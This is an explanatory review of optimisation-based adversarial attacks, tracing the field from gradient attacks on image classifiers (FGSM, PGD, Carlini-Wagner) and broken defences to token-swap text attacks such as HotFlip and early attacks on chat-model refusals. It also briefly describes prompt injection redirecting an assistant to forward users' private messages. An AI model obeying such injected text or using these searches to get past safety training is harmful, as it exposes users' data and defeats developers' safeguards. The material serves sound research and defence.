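# Optimisation-based adversarial attacks on large language models: from image attacks to working text attacks

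## How language models read text, and what an optimisation attack tries to do

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, and users look for wordings that get around the refusals. People wrote many of the early ones by hand. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying harmful output and needed some examples. An optimisation-based adversarial attack uses an algorithm to find the wording. The algorithm starts from some string, measures how likely the model is to give the unwanted answer, then changes the string and measures again, often for hundreds of rounds. The result may be gibberish to a human reader. Researchers call it an adversarial example, meaning an input built to make a model behave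 wrongly.

Searches of this kind have fooled image classifiers since 2013, but they mostly failed against chat models until July 2023, largely because of how language models read text.

### From a sentence to probabilities

A language model might be asked to continue the phrase "So long and thanks for", a running example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Software first splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common short words usually stay whole, while a longer one may be split, as "eating" is split into "eat" and "ing" in the chapter *Neural Models for Sequences*. Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. In an example from the chapter *Transformers*, "thanks" is number 5 and "for" is number 4000. These numbers are only labels, so token 6 need not resemble token 5.

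Token labels are no use for arithmetic, so the model needs another representation. It can represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The vector for "thanks" has its 1 at position 5. The model also has a large table, learned in training, with one row of numbers per token. Multiplying the one-hot vector for "thanks" by this table picks out row 5, which is the token's embedding. In the original transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models build on, an embedding had 512 numbers. A program could simply look up row 5, but using one-hot vectors turns the whole model into a function of ordinary numbers, which an attacker can study with calculus.

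After many layers of arithmetic on the embeddings, the model produces a score for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks a token, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

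Suppose the draw gives "all". In the textbook's example the next token is then "the" with probability 0.77, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same rule covers a reply of any length. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write $x_{1:n}$ for an input of $n$ tokens and $x_{n+1:n+H}$ for a reply of $H$ tokens. The probability of the whole reply is then

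$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\times p(x_{n+2}\mid x_{1:n+1})\times\cdots\times p(x_{n+H}\mid x_{1:n+H-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one reply token given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A particular 20-token reply has a probability of only about 0.12 even if every token has a probability of 0.9.

A chatbot adds text around the user's words. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come first, and special markers show where each message begins and ends. Carlini and colleagues point out that this constrains an attacker, who can write anything inside a message but cannot alter the markers, including the one directly before the model's reply.

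### Loss, gradient and the swap at the heart of the attack

A loss is a number that a procedure is designed to lower. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen output. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle. For example, "all the" has a loss of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. A reply with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and a one-in-a-million reply has a loss of about 13.8.

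The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the input changes slightly. With a single variable, it is the slope. Suppose the loss is $L(x)=(x-3)^2$ and $x$ starts at 5, where the loss and the slope are both 4. Because the slope is positive, lowering $x$ slightly lowers the loss. If $x$ moves to 4.6, the loss predicted from the slope is 2.4, and the true loss is 2.56. Repeating such small steps is called gradient descent, and it brings $x$ towards 3. The prediction is accurate only near the point where the gradient is computed. For a single step from 5 to 1, the predicted loss is −12, which is impossible for a square, and the true loss is 4, the same as at the start.

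Training uses this machinery on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, embeddings included. The text stays fixed, the loss is the negative log probability of each correct next token, and gradient descent changes the weights. An attack turns this around. The weights stay fixed and the input changes. Zou and colleagues state the task as

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal I}\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal I|}}\;-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

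where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\mathcal I$ is the set of positions the attacker may fill, and $x^{\star}$ is the output the attacker wants. In their attack those positions form an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request, and $x^{\star}$ is only the opening of a compliant reply, the target prefix.

The attack does not change the model, so another user who sends an ordinary message afterwards gets the same model as before.

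### The refusals an attacker has to undo

A model trained only on web text seldom refuses requests and follows instructions poorly. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) quote an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Developers therefore add two kinds of training. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to a large set of written instructions, and some of those responses can be refusals. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which mixing 500 safety examples into a much larger set substantially reduced harmful output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chat model towards replies that score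 well. In the textbook's example, the preferred reply to a question about how to embezzle money is a refusal on the grounds that embezzling is a felony. Papers on these attacks call a model with this training "aligned". Zou and colleagues say they use the word narrowly, to mean ensuring that a model does not generate harmful content, although it can cover much wider efforts to fit AI to human values.

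This training moves probability from compliant replies to refusals, but it cannot bring the probability of a compliant reply to exactly zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much remains by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, 100 times each, with no attack and a common default sampling setting. For half of the requests, another language model acting as judge classed at least one answer as harmful. The figure is rough, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject, but it fits their description of refusal as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". Because a compliant reply is already among the model's possible outputs, the attacker's search only has to make it likely.

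### Who attacks, and with what access

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attackers. In a jailbreak, a malicious user talks to the model directly to get an answer that the developer trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, a malicious third party plants text in something the model will read on behalf of an honest user, such as an email that an AI assistant opens. The text redirects the assistant, perhaps to forward private messages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content harmful to the public, whereas injections harm particular users by leaking their data or acting in their name.

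Some papers draw the line differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the two terms are often conflated, and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the attacker is a user who overrides an application's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines injection by its mechanism, as attacker text overriding a trusted instruction because the model fails to keep the two apart. By this definition, a customer who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has committed an injection, though under Carlini and colleagues' scheme the customer is simply a malicious user. The distinction makes little difference to the mathematics, because the same search can serve either attacker, with a different target output and different positions in the input open to change.

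An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with a model published for download. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs, into two cases. Some services return scores for the possible next tokens, often as log probabilities. An attacker can use these to compute a loss for each string tried, but has no gradient to guide the next attempt. Other services return only text, so a failed attempt may yield only another refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls the case with log probabilities "gray-box". The American standards agency NIST (2025) uses that term more broadly, for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture without its weights.

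White-box attacks are relevant even to a company that keeps its weights secret. According to NIST, they test a system against the worst-case adversary. They also matter in practice because an attacker can optimise a string on a public model and then try it on a private one, which is called a transfer attack.

### Counting successes

Researchers report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. A person or an automated judge decides which outputs count. The simplest automated judge is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Others are classifiers trained on human ratings, or language models given written scoring instructions. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks and scored the results with one automated judge of each kind. The table gives some of their success rates on 50 requests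 to Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues.

| Input to Vicuna-7B | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with GCG suffix | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Request translated into a less common language | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| Request reworded to persuade | 92% | 18% | 100% |
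| Unaltered request | 30% | 4% | 24% |

Averaged over three models, the translation attack had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model. In 31 of 50 Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues checked, the model had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but gives no harmful help. Always using the strictest judge would not fix the problem, because the trained classifier is more lenient than the language-model judge on translation but stricter on persuasion. Without human labels for the same responses, the study cannot establish which judge errs more.

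A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look safer than the other if it makes different kinds of errors on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successful attacks but also labels 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it correctly labels 76% of the successful attacks and labels 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%.

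They also object to how papers count attempts. The success rate is usually the share of requests broken, and a request counts as broken if any attempt on it works. In one published comparison, GCG reached 31% on a Llama 2 model and a rival method reached 89%, but GCG had one reply per request and the rival had 392. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things, and that any new attack scored this way should first beat plain repetition of the request. That demand is fair, and it weakens many of the field's headline numbers. It does less to weaken the finding that an attack exists, because one verified success is enough to show that.

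### A pixel can move a little, a token cannot

A classifier receives an image as a grid of brightness values. An attacker can raise one pixel from 120 to 121, lower its neighbour by 1, and make similar changes across the whole picture, using the gradient to choose each direction. Because the changes are small, the gradient's prediction of their effect holds, and the picture may look the same to a person. NIST notes that images have a "continuous domain", so gradient methods apply to them directly.

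An attacker can't take such a step from "thanks" towards "for". The embedding table has a row for each, and the model could compute with a point halfway between them, but no text corresponds to that point. An attacker with the weights can still compute a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. This gives one number per vocabulary entry, which estimates how the loss would respond to a shift towards that token. However, acting on the estimate means moving the 1 all the way from one entry to another, like the jump from 5 to 1 in the example with the square, where the slope was no help.

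An attacker cannot check every possible suffix. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Even one step of the search takes about 600,000 runs of the model if it tries every single-token change to one suffix. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues thought in June 2023 that ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to be effective on text. More than two years later, with much better attacks available, Nasr and colleagues still described the space of prompts as "vast and discrete" and gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable.

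## 2013 to 2018: Gradient attacks on image classifiers

Attacks on learned classifiers started with spam. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied how a spammer could get past a filter, for instance by adding words that are common in legitimate email. These filters were linear, meaning they added up one weight per word, so the attacker only had to learn which words had helpful weights. Many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers, such as neural networks, would be harder to fool, but two papers from 2013 showed that they were vulnerable too.

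### Malicious PDFs and ostriches

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked classifiers that compute a continuous score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Their algorithm starts from a malicious input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the input is now more than a set distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

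They tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files, which classified files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they only let the attacker add keywords. Five to ten additions got a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who couldn't see the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files labelled by the real detector, then attacking the substitute.

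The neural networks in this test looked much more robust because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the search continued and many more files evaded detection. The paper also briefly covers inputs that can take only discrete values, such as keyword counts. For these, the attacker computes the gradient and, among the valid neighbours that lower the objective, picks the one whose direction best matches the gradient.

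Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to images and introduced the term "adversarial example". Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$. They approximated this by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l),$$

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards the wrong label, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. A standard gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS did the search, once for each of several values of $c$.

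The attack succeeded on every image and network tested. AlexNet, an influential image classifier at the time, labelled all the altered photographs in the paper's illustration as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Random noise was far less effective. When noise about 16 times larger than the adversarial changes made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but it classified none of the adversarial versions correctly.

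### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in rare pockets of the input space that random sampling would almost never hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which also led to an attack that needed much less computation.

Take a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$. A change $\eta$ to the image moves the score by $w^\top\eta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. In symbols, $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the score rises by

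$$w^\top\eta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each weight has size 0.1, and each pixel may change by 0.01. Each pixel then contributes 0.001, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, the total is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. In a two-class softmax, a shift of 10 takes the probability of the wrong class from 1% to more than 99%. If the direction of each change were random instead, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.1. This is why random noise has so little effect, and why an attacker can shift the score further on images with more pixels.

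A neural network is not linear, but for small changes the gradient predicts its loss well and can stand in for the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's training loss, $\theta$ its weights and $y$ the correct label. This attacker will accept any wrong answer, and so raises the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wanted a particular output would instead lower the loss on that output. The attack requires only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with $\epsilon=0.25$, a change that leaves the digits readable to people. A good network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

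FGSM's success does not prove the linear explanation. The networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divide their input space into many regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, although the linear explanation, taken literally, would place them in the same one. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the score of the wrong class rises in nearly a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The output can stay close to linear across many regions, which is enough for a gradient attack to work.

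### Many small steps

Because the slope changes along the way, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step of FGSM by several small ones in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random image in which every pixel is within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
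2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If there is time, restart from other random points and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, in which $\Pi$ stands for the projection onto the set $x+\mathcal S$ of allowed images:

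$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set $\epsilon$ to 8 brightness levels and $\alpha$ to 2. A pixel that starts at 120 can range from 112 to 128. If it is at 127 and the gradient points upwards, the step raises it to 129 and the projection lowers it to 128.

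Such a search is not guaranteed to find the most damaging image. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had almost the same loss. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

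PGD limits the change and looks for the most damage within the limit. Carlini and Wagner instead choose the wrong label $t$ and look for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term measures the size of the change. Depending on $p$, it is the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, or the largest change to any one pixel. $Z$ is the network's scores before the softmax. If the highest-scoring other class has a score of 5 and the target class a score of 2, then $f$ is 3, and the optimisation tries to reduce this gap. With $\kappa=0$, $f$ stays at 0 once the target class leads, so the optimisation then only shrinks the change. With a larger $\kappa$, the optimisation keeps lowering $f$ until the target leads by that margin. A binary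 search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack succeeds.

Attacks that took many steps succeeded far more often than FGSM, which takes one. With a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, its many-step version on 99% and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 100%. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

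Carlini and Wagner's search used fractional brightness levels, but image files store only whole ones. They ignored this during the search and rounded at the end. Where rounding spoiled the result, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and the repair never failed. This matters for text attacks because rounding moves a pixel by at most half a brightness level, while tokens have no such fine steps.

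### One pattern for many images and many networks

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. If the network still gives an image its original label with the current pattern added, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would alter the label, adds it to the pattern, and scales the pattern back if it has grown too large. It stops when the pattern fools the network on a set share of the images.

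The patterns changed no pixel by more than 10 levels and altered the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. They were made from 10,000 training images, but a pattern made from only 500 still fooled one network on more than 30% of new images. Any change of label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than producing a chosen output. Most of the fooled images received one of a few dominant labels.

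The patterns also fooled networks that were not used to compute them. A pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5%. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet transferred less well, fooling GoogLeNet on 78.9% of images but other networks on only 39.2% to 46.2%.

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen such transfer in 2013, though the effect was smaller than their summary suggests. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial examples for the first network caused 5.9% errors on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. The second network's error reached 43% only when they enlarged the changes by more than half, while the error from noise stayed below 3%. Examples that barely fool one network often don't fool another, but pushing them further past the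 decision boundary makes them more likely to transfer.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave a geometric explanation for why attacks transfer between networks in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They looked for many attack directions at right angles to each other around a given image, and found that the successful ones span a large connected region. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the examples that fooled both formed a space of 25 dimensions. The more dimensions such regions have, the more likely two networks' regions are to overlap. The networks' decision boundaries also lay at similar distances from ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues objected that this explanation misses some attacks, because with larger changes to the image they found adversarial examples even in directions that ran against the gradient at the original image.

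In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different kind of explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Images contain faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that people do not notice but that do predict the label. A tiny change to an image can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so a change that reverses them for one network misleads the others too. In their main experiment, they trained a new classifier only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had targeted. The labels looked mistaken to a person, yet the classifier did far better than chance on ordinary images with correct labels, so the adversarial changes must have carried real information about the classes. This explanation is compatible with the geometric account, which describes where shared adversarial examples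 lie but not why training puts them there.

### Defences, and the attacks that broke them

Defensive distillation, one of the most promising early defences, trains a second network to copy the softened probabilities of a first. In its inventors' tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this drop to the inputs to the softmax, which distillation had made so large (about 100 times larger at the recommended setting) that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. The adversarial examples were still there, but existing attacks had no gradient to guide them. With those inputs scaled back down and two minor changes, a standard attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which skips the softmax, succeeded 100% of the time.

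Other researchers tried to detect adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use, and all ten failed once the attacker chose a suitable loss for each. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that this is easy because an attacker who treats the attack as an optimisation problem can add further criteria to the objective. If a detector gives a suspicion score, the attacker can add that score to the loss and lower both together.

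The broadest test was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that they withstood white-box attacks but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence left the attacker with a gradient that was missing, random or useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

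They had a technique for each kind of obstacle. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step to compute the output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs a long clean-up procedure that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over images that the procedure would leave unchanged. The table compares each defence's accuracy under attack in the defenders' own tests with its accuracy under the new attacks.

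| Defence | Defenders' test | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel's brightness in steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with training on adversarial images | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar repairs | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the random resizing defence dismissed an attack that averaged over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The brightness coding is the closest of these defences to the problem of text. It turned each pixel into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000, and a slight change in brightness usually left the code unchanged. A smooth approximation of the coding defeated it because neighbouring codes still represented similar shades, which is not true of neighbouring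 token numbers and the tokens they represent.

Two checks could have exposed these defences earlier. An attack that takes many small steps should never do worse than one that takes a single large step, and an attacker with the network's weights should never do worse than one without them. If either does worse, the search is probably stuck and the network may be no safer than before. The defence that combined brightness coding with adversarial training failed the second check in its designers' own results. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack, which used the weights, but 67% on adversarial images made for a different network.

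Athalye and colleagues concluded from such cases, building on earlier advice by Carlini, Wagner and Mądry's group, that a defence must be tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the attack must change as well. The rule follows from the fact that a defender has to withstand every method of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. It later applied equally to defences for chat models.

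### What adversarial training bought

The two defences whose claims survived the 2018 study both trained the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part is an attack that looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the changed images. In practice, PGD makes an adversarial version of each training image, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies that version correctly.

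What the network learns depends on the quality of the inner attack. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM images and cut the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group later found that training on FGSM images gives no robustness against PGD when the allowed changes are large. The network learns to classify the images that FGSM produces but remains vulnerable to other adversarial images.

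Training against PGD was the best defence of the period, but it still failed on more than half of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in the paper, which could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, so their attacks did not lower it meaningfully. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so errors more than doubled. Each update of the weights needed seven additional gradient computations to build the attack. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image. The training protected mainly against the kind of change it used, here a small shift in every pixel, and gave only limited protection against changes measured in another way.

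Nobody finds adversarial images by hand, because the attack depends on thousands of tiny changes that all push the model's output in the same direction. A computer finds them in minutes or less, so researchers who moved on to language models had good reason to expect that a fast gradient method would beat human effort. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that it did for chat models that accept images. For text, the closest this early work came to a method was a passage by Biggio and colleagues on choosing the valid neighbour that best matches the gradient.

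## 2017 to early 2023: Swapping tokens by gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) turned Biggio and colleagues' rule for discrete inputs into a practical text attack. It used the gradient to estimate how every possible one-character change would affect a text classifier. Three later methods, universal adversarial triggers, AutoPrompt and ARCA, keep that estimate and mostly differ in how much they rely on it.

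### One gradient for every possible swap

HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time, each character entering as a one-hot vector. To replace character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$, the attacker moves the 1 in that vector from entry $a$ to entry $b$. Entry $a$ changes by −1, entry $b$ changes by +1, and nothing else in the input changes. The gradient predicts the effect of any change by multiplying each entry's slope by the amount that the entry moves and adding up the results. With only two entries moving, the sum is short:

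$$L(x_{a\to b})-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

If the slope is 0.2 for the current letter and 1.5 for the proposed one, the estimated change in $L$ is 1.3. $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, so this attacker, like one using FGSM, wants the largest increase.

The estimate takes little compute because the gradient has an entry for every possible character at every position, including characters not currently there. A 200-character text with a 96-character alphabet allows 19,000 single-character changes. Measuring the effect of each one exactly takes 19,000 forward passes, meaning runs of the model from input to output. HotFlip needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back through the model to compute the gradient. It then estimates the effect of each change by subtracting one gradient entry from another.

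One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten best altered texts, ranked by the sum of their estimated changes, then computes a new gradient for each, adds one more flip and again keeps the best ten. For 20 flips in the 200-character text, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, whereas scoring every option exactly would take almost four million forward passes.

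Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects, letting it change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, counting only wrong answers given with at least 0.9 confidence. When the minimum confidence was 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about a South African township's centenary from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

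They also trained a classifier on texts altered by HotFlip, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered stories. The rate stayed high partly because training used a quick version of the attack, which made all its flips after a single gradient computation, while the test used the full beam search. Image classifiers trained on FGSM images were also vulnerable to stronger attacks.

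Researchers still use the estimate. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents planted where a language model will retrieve them, because exact scoring would require one forward pass per vocabulary token at every step. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to select word changes that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.

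### Why the altered text had to keep its meaning

An image attack can leave a picture looking the same, but a reader can see any change to a text. Worse for the attacker, the change may alter the correct answer. If someone changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", a sentiment classifier is right to switch from positive to negative. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that such a change defeats the purpose of the attack. To demonstrate an error, the attacker has to change the model's answer without changing the correct one.

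Misspellings mostly meet this condition. HotFlip could change a character only if the result was not a known word. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify the stories, and median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions. Misspellings affected the classifier more because it computed embeddings from the characters it received. For example, it placed the misspelling "loral" closer to "moral" and "coral" than to "local".

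Swapping whole words was much harder. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules, the attack found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a hostile review called the film's title a "good" name, and the attack changed "good" to "terrific". Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat.

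Other groups reported far higher success rates with synonyms, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that many of the altered sentences no longer meant the same thing. They tested two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier errs. The changes introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. People rated whether the meaning had survived, on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. When Morris and colleagues added a grammar checker to TextFooler and tightened its similarity thresholds until people did on average agree, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

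The rules also distorted comparisons between search algorithms. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones.

Much of the work on text attacks in this period went into deciding which changes to allow. Requiring changes to preserve meaning also made gradients less useful, because a word has few acceptable synonyms and an attacker can try them all. TextFooler used no gradient and needed only 77 queries per film review on average under its original rules. A gradient estimate saves the most work when any token in the vocabulary may replace any other, as when an attacker doesn't care what the added text means.

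### From wrong labels to chosen replies

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, wanted to know whether any input would make a dialogue model insult its user. A helpful assistant should not do this whatever the user types, so they dropped the requirement that the input resemble a real sentence or preserve the meaning of one.

They first tried a continuous relaxation, which lets the input be any list of numbers during the search and turns it into words at the end. Using a model trained on technical-support chats, they optimised the embeddings directly and found inputs that produced 95% of a list of ordinary replies and 7.2% of a list of malicious ones. When they instead optimised the one-hot vectors, with a penalty that pushed them towards a single non-zero entry, the figures were 63.4% and 1.7%. Both figures fell to zero when they rounded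 each vector to the nearest actual word, whereas Carlini and Wagner could always repair the damage that rounding did to their image attacks.

He and Glass therefore kept real words in the input throughout. At each position in turn, their algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words, about 1% of the vocabulary, runs the model with each one and keeps the word with the lowest loss. The search rarely made an insult the model's most likely reply. But it found inputs that made a significant number of malicious replies about as probable, word for word, as normal ones, so the model could produce them when it picks its words at random. Most of these inputs were ungrammatical.

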